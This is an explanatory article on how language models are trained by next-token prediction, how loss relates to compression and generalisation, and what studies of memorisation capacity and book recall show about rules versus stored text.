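# Next-token prediction, world models and generalisation, and what sudden drops in loss show

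## What a language model is trained to do, and what its loss measures

A language model is a computer program that takes the opening of a passage and assigns a probability to every token, or small piece of text, that could come next. Developers train it by running a large body of writing through a neural network, a system of simple arithmetic units whose behaviour depends on numbers called weights. They adjust the weights until the network gives high probabilities to the tokens that actually came next. This task is called next-token prediction, and the long first stage of training devoted to it is called pretraining.

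Researchers disagree about what a network has to learn to predict the next token well. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) describes two camps. One thinks networks mimic surface features of their training data, while the other suspects that powerful networks build internal models of the process that produced the data. Much of the evidence comes from a single number, the loss, and how it falls during training.

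### Tokens, probabilities and loss

A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and predicts, usually a word or part of a word. A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts text into tokens from a fixed list, the vocabulary, which often has 50,000 entries or more. At each position the model takes in the tokens so far and returns one probability for each entry in the vocabulary, and these probabilities add up to 1. Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the probability of the whole passage, an identity that Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes as

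p(x₀, …, xₙ) = p(x₀) × p(x₁ | x₀) × … × p(xₙ | x₀, …, xₙ₋₁)

where the bar means "given". A model that predicts next tokens is therefore also a model of whole texts.

The loss scores these predictions. For a text of N tokens,

loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(next token | earlier tokens)

where the sum runs over every token in the text. Only the probability of the token that really came next enters the formula. The logarithm turns the product of probabilities into a sum and makes confident mistakes expensive: a token that had probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, a token that had probability 0.01 adds 4.61, and a token that had probability zero would make the loss infinite.

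Suppose a model reads "The cat sat down." and gives the five tokens these (invented) probabilities:

| Token | Probability | Cost in nats (−ln p) | Cost in bits (−log₂ p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.05 | 3.00 | 4.32 |
| cat | 0.01 | 4.61 | 6.64 |
| sat | 0.10 | 2.30 | 3.32 |
| down | 0.20 | 1.61 | 2.32 |
| . | 0.50 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| Total | 1 in 200,000 | 12.21 | 17.61 |

The loss is the total divided by five, which is 2.44 nats per token, or 3.52 bits per token. Nats come from the natural logarithm and bits from the logarithm to base 2, and one nat equals about 1.44 bits. The sentence has 17 characters, counting spaces and the full stop, so the total of 17.61 bits works out to 17.61 / 17 = 1.04 bits per character. Many papers report bits per byte, which is nearly the same for plain English text because each ordinary character takes one byte. *Byte Language Models* (2026) converts nats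 per token to bits per byte by multiplying the loss by the number of tokens, then dividing by the number of bytes and by ln 2.

A loss of zero would mean that the model gave probability 1 to every token that came next. No model can do this on new text, because the earlier words don't fully determine what a writer will choose next. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) fitted the losses of over 400 models with the formula L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where N is now the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. The last two terms shrink as N and D grow, while E is constant. Hoffmann and colleagues interpret E as the entropy of natural text, which is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have.

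A uniform guess, at the other extreme, gives every vocabulary entry the same probability, so its loss is the logarithm of the vocabulary size. With 50,000 entries that is about 11 nats per token, compared with about 2 for a typical trained model, according to *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025). On the sentence about the cat, the uniform guess would have a loss of 4.6 bits per character. Some papers report perplexity instead, which is e raised to the loss in nats. Perplexity is 1 for a perfect predictor and equals the vocabulary size for a uniform one, according to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021). The model in the example has a perplexity of 11.5, roughly equivalent to a uniform guess among eleven or twelve tokens.

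Most of a language model's improvement over a uniform guess comes early in training. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) reports that the loss on text kept out of training was 3.15 after the first billion tokens and 1.85 after 270 billion. Whatever a model learns late in training can therefore change the loss only within a small range.

Losses from different tokenizers are hard to compare because loss per token depends on how finely the tokenizer cuts the text. Bits per byte also depends on the tokenizer, as Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) show in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*. The closely related bits per character was meant to avoid this problem, and *Low-Resource Language Modelling of South African Languages* (2021) describes it as independent of the tokenization. Schaeffer and Koyejo scored untrained models that guess uniformly, and found that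 a vocabulary of about 24,000 gave the lowest bits per byte on English web text. A larger vocabulary means fewer tokens per byte but more bits per token, and the two effects do not cancel. The problem does not arise when researchers follow one model, with one tokenizer, through its training.

The same paper also reports that, among trained models with different tokenizers, bits per byte on a benchmark's own text predicted the benchmark score poorly, with a correlation of −0.30 at best. Schaeffer and Koyejo point out that the loss on a correct answer depends on its form and wording as well as its content, whereas a multiple-choice score depends only on which option the model ranks highest. Because loss is an average over everything in the text, two models with the same loss can be good at different things.

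### How training changes the network

The weights start out random, and the first predictions are close to a uniform guess. Training then repeats one step many thousands of times. The network processes a batch of text, and the training program computes the loss. The program then calculates the gradient, which is how fast the loss would change as each weight changed. It moves each weight a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss: new weight = old weight − (step size × gradient). This procedure is called gradient descent. It does not specify how the network should predict, so a change that lowers the loss might help the network store a phrase or carry a digit in a sum. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* uses this to argue that the training task does not describe the computation inside the network, just as natural selection for reproduction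 does not describe what a person thinks while solving a maths problem. This answers the claim that a next-token predictor must be shallow, but it does not show what any particular network has learned.

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a long list of numbers for each position in the text, which begins as a code for the token at that position. Each layer of the network computes something from the list and adds the result back in. The running total is called the residual stream, and it carries information from earlier layers to later ones. Attention moves information between positions. At each position, an attention component computes a query and compares it with labels computed at that position and the earlier ones. It then copies in a mixture of information from those positions, weighted towards the best matches. It cannot use later positions, because they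 hold the tokens that the model has to predict. After the last layer, the network turns the list at each position into probabilities for the next token.

### Training loss and held-out loss

Training loss is the loss on the text the network learns from. Developers also set some text aside and measure the loss on that, which is called the held-out loss, validation loss or test loss. A network generalises when it predicts well on examples that were not in its training data. It memorises when it stores particular training examples, which helps it predict those examples but not new ones. A network that only memorised could have a very low training loss and still have a high held-out loss.

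In most pretraining, training loss and test loss are nearly equal. Min (2026) notes in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* that developers usually make a single pass over a very large corpus. The program computes the loss on each batch before using it to update the weights, so the batch is as new to the network as any held-out passage. Hoffmann and colleagues relied on this when they used smoothed training loss as an unbiased estimate of test loss. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) reports a direct comparison in which the two losses matched to roughly the sampling error of the held-out measurement.

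Training loss matches held-out loss only when the held-out text is of the same kind as the training text. In *Predictable Scale* (2025), the lowest training loss was 2.279 and the lowest held-out loss was 2.038, a wide gap, though the same training settings produced both. In such a case, comparisons between runs still carry over from training loss to held-out loss, but the loss values themselves do not.

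When a network trains in a single pass over its data, memorising one batch doesn't help it predict the next unless the two share text. A fall in training loss can therefore be evidence about generalisation. Min points out that real training sets contain natural duplicates and that developers deliberately repeat high-quality text. With some allowance for this overlap, single-pass training loss is a good stand-in for held-out loss.

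From the second pass over the data onwards, every batch has already been used to update the weights, so the training loss no longer measures loss on unseen text. *QLoRA Fine-Tuning of Ministral LLM for Sequence-to-Function Protein Annotation* (2026) describes further training of an existing language model on descriptions of proteins. Early in the first pass the training and held-out losses were 1.004 and 0.997, and after three passes they were 0.290 and 0.470. With more repetition the held-out loss can rise while the training loss keeps falling. *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (Yang, Miao and Bordelon, 2026) reports this after roughly 9 to 14 epochs (complete passes) in small models trained on 10 to 100 million tokens. A little repetition is nearly harmless. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026), two epochs over 25 billion tokens gave 1.0308 bits per byte and one epoch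 over 50 billion fresh tokens gave 1.0296, a difference too small for the experiment to resolve.

### Looking inside the network

A low held-out loss shows that a network predicts new text well, but not how it does so. Li and colleagues give the example of a program that predicts every next board in tic-tac-toe by looking up the move sequence in a table. Its predictions are perfect, but it would be unhelpful to say that it has a model of the game.

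A world model is an internal representation that the network uses to predict text. It represents the state of what the text describes and how that state changes. Zhu's definition includes any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports understanding, prediction or decisions, while Li and colleagues require only a representation of the state, not of the effects of actions. An agent model represents some feature of the writer or speaker, such as their skill, beliefs or aims, and the network uses it to predict what they will say.

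Li and colleagues make the idea testable by dividing the network in two at some layer. The first part turns the text into activations, the numbers the network computes as it runs, and the second part turns the activations into an output. If the text is a list of chess moves, the state is the position on the board. The activations contain a model of the board if some simple function of them gives the same position that a person would get by looking at the board. The function has to be simple because a complicated one could work out the position itself, so its success wouldn't show that the network had done so.

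Researchers look for that function by training a probe, a small classifier that reads a property out of the activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but it may already have been easy to read from the input. Li and colleagues note that plain counts of which words occur together contain a rough map of geography and of social facts, so finding such a map inside a language model does not prove that the network derived it. A probe also does not show that the network uses the information. One part of the activations could contain the board position while the later layers use only another part.

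To show that a network uses a representation, researchers must intervene by changing the network's internals or its training, then check whether its behaviour changes as they expected. Li and colleagues describe an early case, a network that Alec Radford and two co-authors trained in 2017 to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. A single unit tracked whether the review was favourable. The network wrote negative reviews when the researchers held that unit at zero and positive ones when they held it at one. The unit is a very small agent model, a representation of the reviewer's mood that affects what comes next. The model is partial because mood alone seldom determines the next character, and a later paper questioned how much the unit contributes to prediction.

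An intervention that fails is harder to interpret than one that succeeds. Several layers of a transformer can read from and write to the same residual stream, so later layers may undo a change made at one layer by restoring the original information. Li and colleagues suggest that an effective intervention may have to act at several layers.

### Pretraining and later training

After pretraining, developers fine-tune the chatbots of 2026, which means training them further on chosen examples, such as questions with good answers. They also apply reinforcement learning, in which the network produces whole answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Zhu credits the whole sequence, including pretraining, with these systems' broad abilities in reasoning and tool use. When a chatbot solves a hard problem, we can't tell from its score alone which stage taught it to do so.

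The best evidence about prediction comes from networks trained only to predict the next token. Some are large language models that researchers examine after pretraining and before any further training. Others are small networks that researchers train from scratch on sequences they generate themselves, such as the moves of a board game. With these sequences, researchers know the true state behind every token and can check a probe against it, but the sequences are far simpler than ordinary text.

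## Why better prediction should call for rules: the compression argument

Gradient descent lowers a network's loss without specifying how the network should predict. Researchers who expect gradient descent to produce rules and world models often argue from data compression. A program that predicts a text well can also store it in few bits. If the text contains enough examples of a regularity, a description that states the regularity is shorter than one that lists the examples. So if training moves a network towards the shortest description of its data, it also moves the network towards rules. The link between prediction and compression is a mathematical fact, but people who accept it disagree about whether training finds short descriptions in real networks.

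### A predictor is a compressor

Compressing a text means writing it in fewer bits so that someone else can recover it exactly. Arithmetic coding, a method from the 1970s, does this with any program that assigns probabilities to the next token, as long as the sender and receiver both have a copy. *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (2025) describes the procedure for a language model. The sender divides the interval from 0 to 1 into one piece for each vocabulary entry, each as wide as that entry's probability. The sender keeps the piece for the actual first token, divides it in proportion to the probabilities for the second token, and continues to the end of the text. The width of the final piece is the product of the probabilities the model gave to the actual tokens, and the sender transmits a binary fraction that lies inside it. The receiver runs the same model, makes the same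 divisions, and recovers each token by finding which piece contains the fraction.

A narrower piece takes more binary digits to locate. A token of probability p adds about −log₂ p bits, which is also its loss. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) states that the length of the whole code is therefore about the sum of the tokens' losses, or the average loss in bits multiplied by the number of tokens. "The cat sat down.", which had a total loss of 17.61 bits in the earlier example, fits into 19 binary digits. With a uniform guess over 50,000 vocabulary entries, it would need about 78.

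*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) traces the idea to Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. In Shannon's *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), a person, rather than a model, guessed a passage letter by letter. The record has a dash for each correct guess and the true letter for each wrong one. The person guessed 89 of the 129 letters correctly, so only 40 letters remained. Shannon pointed out that an identical twin, who would make exactly the same guesses, could restore the passage from this record.

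Language models compress text much better than ordinary software does. *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* cites a 2023 result in which Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, outperformed the standard tools gzip and LZMA2. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) reports that models trained mainly on text could also compete with specialised compressors on other kinds of data. These comparisons leave out the size of the model. At two bytes per weight, Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes, so sending any smaller file uncompressed would take less data than sending the model along with the compressed file.

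### When a rule costs less than stored answers

A count that includes the model has two terms:

total cost = length of the model + length of the data given the model

Statisticians call this a two-part code. The first term is the length of a file from which the receiver could rebuild the model. The second is the loss over the whole dataset, in bits. A more complex model is worth having only if it saves more bits on the data than it adds to the file.

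Suppose the data are sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 999, and the receiver already has the questions and needs only the answers. There are 1,000 × 1,000 = 1,000,000 possible questions. The answers run from 0 to 1,998, so without any knowledge of addition, each one takes log₂ 1,999, or about 11, bits to send. Totals near the middle of that range are more common, but a code that uses this fact shortens each answer by only 0.3 bits. Storing the answers in the model doesn't help, because each one makes the model 11 bits longer. Now suppose that a program for addition takes 10,000 bits, a figure chosen only for illustration.

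| Different sums in the data | Stored answers (bits) | Rule (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,100 | 10,000 |
| 909 | 9,999 | 10,000 |
| 910 | 10,010 | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 110,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 11,000,000 | 10,000 |

The rule becomes the shorter description at the 910th example, when the data contain less than a thousandth of the possible sums. At that point the two descriptions are almost equally long, but the stored answers don't help with a sum that is not in the data, so encoding its answer takes another 11 bits. The rule gives the right answer a probability close to 1, so encoding it takes almost no extra bits. This is why a short description of the training data can be evidence of generalisation.

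Repetition does not change the break-even point. If every sum appears ten times, the model still needs to store its answer only once, so only the number of different sums matters. Errors raise the break-even point slightly. If one answer in a hundred is wrong, the rule needs about 0.19 extra bits per sum to mark and correct the exceptions, and it takes fewer bits than storing the answers after about 925 different sums.

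Simpler regularities shorten the description after fewer examples. The last digit of a sum depends only on the last digits of the two numbers. A table of these last digits has 100 entries of 3.3 bits each, or 332 bits, and saves 3.3 bits on every answer, so including it shortens the total description once there are more than 100 examples. With this table, each answer takes about 7.7 bits, and the full rule does not give the shortest description until there are about 1,260 examples. As the data grow, the shortest description changes from stored answers to a partial pattern and then to the full rule.

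A longer rule needs proportionally more examples before it saves space. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, guesses in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) that a neural network could store tens of thousands of sums in the space an addition algorithm would occupy. If so, the rule would save space only after tens of thousands of examples, which is still a small part of the million.

### What remains to learn as the loss falls

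Gwern wrote the essay after OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, in May 2020. The essay extends the reasoning from sums to all written English. People's writing depends on logic, cause and effect, and the facts of history, so a model that has already learned the easy regularities can lower its loss further only by learning these harder ones. The essay gives a rough timetable, based on Gwern's experience training small networks to predict one character at a time.

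| Loss (bits per character) | What the model has learned |
|---|---|
| 8 | Nothing: it gives every byte the same probability |
| About 5 | How common each letter is, and how often spaces occur |
| 3 to 4 | Which words exist, with punctuation and plurals |
| Below 3 | Which words tend to occur near one another |
| About 2 | Enough word order for sentences to begin to make sense |
| 1 to 2 | Pronouns and genre, with a few human-sounding sentences at a time |
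| About 0.7 | Gwern's estimate of human performance |

Gwern calls these numbers illustrative, and they are not measurements of a particular model, but one can be checked using his example "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream". A model that chose between "he" and "she" at random would have a loss of one bit on the pronoun. The sentence has 73 characters, so always getting the pronoun right would reduce the loss by 1/73, or about 0.014, bits per character. This agrees with Gwern's figure of under 0.02. The average reduction over ordinary text would be smaller, because few characters depend on such a choice. Gwern estimates that some other mistakes, such as calling a character dead ten sentences after calling him alive, add less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character to the loss.

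Gwern concludes that the last bits are "deepest", meaning that the final small reductions in loss require most of what people mean by intelligence. The pronoun example supports part of this claim, because it shows that a mistake obvious to any reader can have almost no effect on the average loss. But a model can also lower its loss by storing more names, dates and quotations, so some late reductions may not come from better reasoning. Gwern lists this among the reasons for doubt.

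The human figure of 0.7 is uncertain. Shannon asked a subject to keep guessing each letter until the guess was right, and recorded the number of tries. Given the previous 100 letters, the subject's first guess was right 80 times out of 100. From the numbers of tries, Shannon calculated that the entropy of English, the loss of an ideal predictor, lay between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter. The upper figure is the number of bits per letter needed to encode the numbers of tries, from which the twin could restore the text, so it is a fair measure of what the subject's guesses achieved. The lower figure is a limit on how well any predictor could do, and Shannon did not show that a person could reach it.

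Gwern's 0.7 is near the low end of Shannon's range. He says he rounded the published estimates down because he thinks such methods underrate people. Other estimates are higher. Teahan and Cleary (1996), in *The Entropy of English Using PPM-Based Models*, cite an upper bound of 1.25 that Cover and King obtained in 1978 from the same text by having people gamble on the next letter. Mahoney's *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation* puts the entropy at 1.1 or less. All the figures that go back to Shannon depend on small samples. In his results, the upper bound rises from 1.7 to 2.1 when the subject sees one more letter, which can only be sampling error because extra context cannot make English less predictable.

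Shannon's alphabet had only 26 letters and a space, whereas a language model must also predict capitals, digits and punctuation. So although the loss of 1.03 bits per byte in the repeated-data experiment described earlier falls inside Shannon's range, it does not show that the model predicted English as well as his subject did. Even an equal average would not show equal understanding, because a model could make up for poor reasoning with a better memory for word frequencies and facts. Gwern's condition is stricter because it requires the model to predict as well as a person on every string.

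### Sutskever's version of the argument

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, linked compression to world models in a conversation with Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker NVIDIA. He called text "a projection of the world" and argued that a network which compresses the statistical correlations in text very well must learn some representation of the process that produced the text (*OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever*, 2023, edited transcript).

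His best-known example is a detective novel with many characters and clues, in which the detective is about to name the criminal on the last page. To predict the name, a reader has to have followed the plot. If there are ten suspects, a reader who guesses at random has a loss of log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, while one who has solved the case has a loss near zero. But a reader who has noticed only that authors tend to choose from three of the ten, perhaps those who seemed least suspicious, can cut the loss by about half without following the clues. The example shows that understanding would improve the prediction, but not how much of that improvement a simpler pattern could provide.

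Sutskever gave a more general account in a 2023 talk at the Simons Institute in Berkeley, reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder explains the secret sauce behind unsupervised learning*. A good compressor given two datasets together should use patterns from one to shorten the other, so the joint file should be no longer than the two separate files combined. The difference in length measures how much the datasets have in common.

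Two files of 700 sums each give a small example. For either file alone, the last-digit table gives the shortest description, at about 5,700 bits, or 11,400 bits for the two described separately. When the files are described together, the full rule takes 10,000 bits, while the last-digit table takes about 11,100. Only the combined files contain enough sums to justify the rule. Pretraining text is a similar mixture, in which the same arithmetic can help with a school exercise, an invoice and a football table.

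Sutskever's ideal compressor would replace a dataset with the shortest program that outputs it. The length of that program is the dataset's Kolmogorov complexity. No real compressor can do better by more than a small constant, once the length of its unpacking program is counted, because the compressed file and that program together are already a program that outputs the data. No algorithm can find the shortest program for every dataset, but Sutskever argued that large networks approximate the ideal, because a network can run small programs and gradient descent searches among them.

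Sutskever cited iGPT as evidence, a 2020 OpenAI experiment that trained a transformer to predict the next pixel in an image. The Decoder reports that the resulting representations worked well for classifying images, even though the original training used no labels. The experiment shows that prediction alone can produce useful representations outside language, but it does not measure how close the network came to the shortest program. Sutskever acknowledged in the talk that his theory did not explain why a simple probe could read those representations.

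### What gradient descent may fail to find

The training program computes the loss, which is the second term of the two-part code, but not the length of the model. Many developers add a small penalty on large weights, but this is at best a rough substitute for measuring that length. They also fix the number of weights in advance, and a network with billions of weights has room for all 11 million bits of the addition table. Lack of space makes a rule necessary only when there are too many cases to store, as with the about 10²⁰ possible pairs of ten-digit numbers.

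Single-pass training gives rules a more direct advantage, because answers stored from earlier batches help only when the same sums come up again. It also allows another way to measure message length. The sender compresses each batch with the current network, then updates the network on that batch. A receiver with the same training program can make the same updates, so the sender doesn't need to transmit the weights. The total message length is the sum of the losses on all the batches, plus the length of the training program. By this measure, the bits needed to convey a rule are the loss that accumulates before the network learns it. A network that learns addition after 5,000 sums has used at most about 55,000 bits by then, while one that only stores answers uses 11 bits for every new sum indefinitely. The calculation shows that learning the rule would shorten the message, but it cannot predict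 whether gradient descent will find it.

Gwern conjectures that a large network contains many smaller models, and that those that have merely fitted the data in different ways may cancel out, leaving the simple solutions. But he concedes in the same essay that "neural nets are lazy", meaning that they learn memorised pieces and superficial features most quickly. If the data are too uniform or training ends too early, the network may reach a low loss and still lack important parts of the solution. He also lists the possibilities that learning to reason takes more text than exists, or that the network is too small to get past surface patterns. He answered these doubts by pointing to GPT-3, which had continued to improve with size and could do tasks that its predecessor could not.

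The blogger nostalgebraist questioned that reply in *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021). Nostalgebraist accepts that more data and computing power will keep lowering the loss, that the loss might eventually approach the entropy of text, and that a model that captured every pattern in text would have a large share of human abilities, but disputes that these abilities will arrive fast enough to matter. They might appear only with the last reduction in loss, which could be so small that researchers would need much larger held-out sets to detect it. By the formula Gwern used for GPT-3, ten times as much computing power lowers the loss by only about a tenth.

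This objection is strongest for skills that text seldom requires. The training signal can be strong even when the average saving is small, because a wrong pronoun adds a whole bit to the loss at its token, and the gradient from that token can be large. But the network needs enough such tokens, and they must require the same change to its weights. Pronouns occur constantly, whereas a novel of 500,000 characters may contain only one sentence that names the murderer. Solving the case then saves less than 0.00001 bits per character, and the next novel has a different solution.

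In a comment on the post, a researcher who writes as janus explained how a small change in loss could matter a great deal. If a task takes 100 tokens and any mistake ruins it, a model with 99 per cent accuracy at each token completes it 37 per cent of the time, and a model with 99.9 per cent accuracy completes it 90 per cent of the time. If the model's probabilities match its accuracy, the improvement lowers the loss by only about 0.013 bits per token. This supports Gwern's view that late reductions in loss can be the valuable ones, but it does not show whether training will produce them.

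nostalgebraist published the post as an unfinished draft and no longer fully endorsed it even then. Later models have gone well beyond its expectation that larger ones would be useful but no smarter than GPT-3. Their success is only partial evidence for the compression argument, however, because developers have added reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining.

Sutskever was more cautious by November 2025. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Ilya Sutskever* (2025), he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called this a fundamental problem. He said a fifteen-year-old has seen a tiny fraction as much data as a model and knows much less, but knows it more deeply and does not make the same mistakes. He also doubted that a hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. He still described pretraining text as the world projected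 by people onto text, but he now thought current training captured that world less well than he had believed.

These remarks are a judgement based on experience rather than measurement, and part of the conversation concerned models after reinforcement learning. Sutskever suggested that companies choose training tasks that resemble the tests, which would raise scores without improving performance elsewhere. He compared such a model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and is later less successful than one who practised for 100. He was also unsure how far pretraining itself generalises, because it is hard to work out how a model relies on its data. A model may make a mistake because the data happened to give too little support at that point.

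Patel asked why models need so much more data than people do. Sutskever suggested that evolution might be part of the answer for vision and movement, which were useful to our ancestors for millions of years. He thought evolution was a poor explanation for mathematics and programming, which are too recent, and took people's ability to learn them as a sign that the human brain has a better way of learning.

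## How much a model can memorise, and how rules are told apart from stored text

The compression argument is strongest when a network has too little room to store its training text. Researchers can measure that room by training a network on text with no rules, so that it can lower the loss only by storing the text. They can then compare the result with the size of a real training set.

### Storage capacity

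When a model gives a high probability to a passage from its training data, the model may have stored the passage or may be able to work it out. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, give the example of a training text that asks for 2¹⁰⁰ and states the 31-digit answer. A model that can multiply could produce the answer without having stored it. To remove this ambiguity, they trained networks on 64-token strings, picking each token independently and at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Earlier tokens gave no information about later ones, so a network could beat a uniform guess only by storing the strings.

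A uniform guess costs log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits per token, or 704 bits per string. For N strings,

stored bits = 704 × N − the network's total loss on those strings, in bits

Morris and colleagues trained transformers with 100,000 to 20 million parameters (weights) on datasets of many sizes. The networks stored small datasets completely. As the datasets grew, the number of stored bits levelled off at a maximum roughly proportional to the number of parameters. A network with 6.86 million parameters stored at most 25.1 million bits, equivalent to about 35,700 strings, or 3.65 bits per parameter. The average over all the networks was 3.51, and the paper's headline figure is 3.6. Each parameter took up 16 bits of memory. Doubling that to 32 bits raised the average capacity only to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra precision was not used for storage.

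These figures are lower bounds, because gradient descent may miss better ways to store the strings. They also required many passes over the data. Training ran for a million batches of 2,048 strings, so each string appeared about 256 times even in a dataset of 8 million. That was not enough repetition for one network, which stored about 3.6 million bits from smaller datasets but only 1.98 million from the 8 million strings. A network trained on each text only once would probably store much less than its capacity.

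*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used random labels in a similar experiment and found about 0.8 bits per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate by Allen-Zhu and Li of about 2 bits per parameter for invented facts. The figure of 3.6 bits per parameter therefore depends on the set-up, but the three estimates differ by no more than a factor of five.

On real text, a network can lower its loss by learning patterns as well as by storing passages. Morris and colleagues separate the two with a second model, the reference, which has trained on much more text and represents general knowledge of the language. If a passage takes 150 bits to encode with the reference and 100 bits with the network under test (invented figures), they count 50 bits as memorised. The count is too low if the reference has stored the same passage, and too high if the network has learned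 a rule that the reference lacks.

Morris and colleagues then trained separate networks on datasets of different sizes, made of deduplicated 64-token passages of web text. Held-out loss rose as the dataset approached a network's capacity and fell rapidly once the dataset exceeded it. Researchers call this double descent because held-out loss can fall, rise and fall again. They suggest that a network that can no longer store passages separately has to use the same weights for several of them, and so learns what the passages have in common. The experiment supports the link with capacity but does not test this explanation directly.

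### The capacity of a real model

Llama 3 8B, Meta's open-weight model, has 8 billion parameters and trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, its capacity is 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. The compressed size of its training text depends on the model's loss. If we assume a loss of 2 nats per token, the typical value given earlier, each token takes 2.9 bits and the whole text takes 43 trillion bits, or 5.4 terabytes. That is 1,500 times the model's capacity. If the loss were half as large, the text would still take 750 times the capacity.

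The compressed size is the right measure because it counts only what the model would have to store to reproduce the text exactly, leaving out whatever it can predict from general patterns. If no passage occurred twice, storing text could lower the average loss by at most 28.8 billion bits / 15 trillion tokens, or about 0.002 bits per token. The model's total improvement over a uniform guess is more than 12 bits per token, so almost all of it must come from patterns that many passages share. These patterns need not be deep, since they include word frequencies and stock phrases as well as grammar and arithmetic.

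This calculation does not rule out memorisation, because it concerns the average over all the text. At about one bit per character, a novel of 500,000 characters compresses to 500,000 bits, and Llama 3 8B would have room for more than 57,000 such novels if it stored nothing else. Repeated passages are also more worth storing, because storing a passage that appears a thousand times lowers the total loss a thousand times as much as storing one that appears once.

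Tests of average passages can easily miss such cases. Morris and colleagues tried to tell from the loss alone whether a passage had been in the training data. Their method scored 0.96 on a network with 1.5 billion parameters trained on 19 million passages, but 0.55 when the training set had 171 million (chance is 0.5). They infer that the method fails on an average passage once a model has trained on 100 or more tokens per parameter. Llama 3 8B trained on nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter.

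### Books and code that models can recall

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, measured memorisation book by book. They tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection that several developers have used for training. They gave a model 50 tokens from a book, calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50, then moved ten characters along and repeated the calculation. They counted a passage as memorised if the probability was at least 0.1 per cent. This threshold is stricter than it looks, because a model that gave each of the 50 tokens a probability of 0.9 would reach only 0.5 per cent for the passage.

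Llama 3.1 70B, a larger model from Meta, had memorised only about 0.6 per cent of random passages from Books3 by this standard. The figures for individual books were very different. The table shows how much of each of two books lies in passages that a model has at least a 1 per cent chance of reproducing.

| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.89% | 0.38% |
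| Llama 1 65B | 25.48% | 0.27% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.34% |

Cooper and colleagues also gave Llama 3.1 70B the opening characters "Mr. and Mrs. D" and searched for the most probable continuation. The model generated a nearly exact copy of the whole *Harry Potter* book, apart from the chapter headings, which their program inserted. This is compatible with limited capacity, because at 3.6 bits per parameter, a 500,000-bit novel would use only about 1/500,000 of a 70-billion-parameter model's capacity.

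A model that had learned only the style of such books could not have produced these results. The researchers checked this by running the same test on novels published after Llama 3.1's training data ended. In one of them, *Great Big Beautiful Life*, no passage except the copyright notice and popular quotations had a probability as high as 10⁻¹³ per cent.

Larger models generally recalled more. Llama 3.1 8B memorised far less than the 70B version, although Meta had included Books3 in the training data of both. But recall also varied among models of similar size. At the 0.1 per cent threshold, coverage of *The Alchemist* was 49.1 per cent for Llama 3.1 70B, but only 3.9 and 5.8 per cent for two models of similar size from DeepSeek and Alibaba. Newer Llama models also tended to recall more than older ones of the same size.

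The evidence on repetition is indirect, because Cooper and colleagues did not control how often each passage appeared in training. The most heavily memorised books were often popular. In Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, the seven largest models all recalled the same two regions, which contain famous quotations copied many times online. Phi 4, a Microsoft model whose training data did not include whole copyrighted books, could still complete a passage of the King James Bible quoted in one of the test books. We would expect these results if repetition makes a passage more worth storing, but quotations may also be easier to memorise for other reasons.

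A model may have stored a passage even when it fails to recall it. Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce about 12.5 per cent of *Beloved* when given 50 tokens of context, and nearly 80 per cent when given 800.

Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Learned or Memorized?*, tested code models for memorisation by making small changes to programming problems that a human would ignore. They measured sensitivity as the largest drop in a model's performance from one level of change to the next. A model that relies on stored solutions should be more sensitive than one that understands the problem. Among eight models, sensitivity reached 0.8 for StarCoder on APPS, a set of problems that had been part of its training data, while QwenCoder stayed below 0.4 on most benchmarks. Djiré and colleagues acknowledge that a large drop can also mean the model never learned to solve that kind of problem. The test therefore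 gives weaker evidence of memorisation than word-for-word recall does.

### Epiplexity: separating structure from randomness

Capacity limits how much a network can store, and recall tests find particular passages that it has stored. Neither measures how much reusable structure it has learned. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a measure of the structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. They start from the two-part code described earlier and add a time limit. Among all programs that can assign probabilities to the data within time T, let P be the one with the lowest total cost. Then

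epiplexity = length of P

time-bounded entropy = expected loss of P on the data, in bits

Epiplexity measures structure, and time-bounded entropy measures what remains unpredictable within the time limit. The random strings in the capacity experiment have high entropy and almost no epiplexity, because "guess uniformly" is a very short program and no program predicts new strings better. A sequence that alternates between 0 and 1 is low in both.

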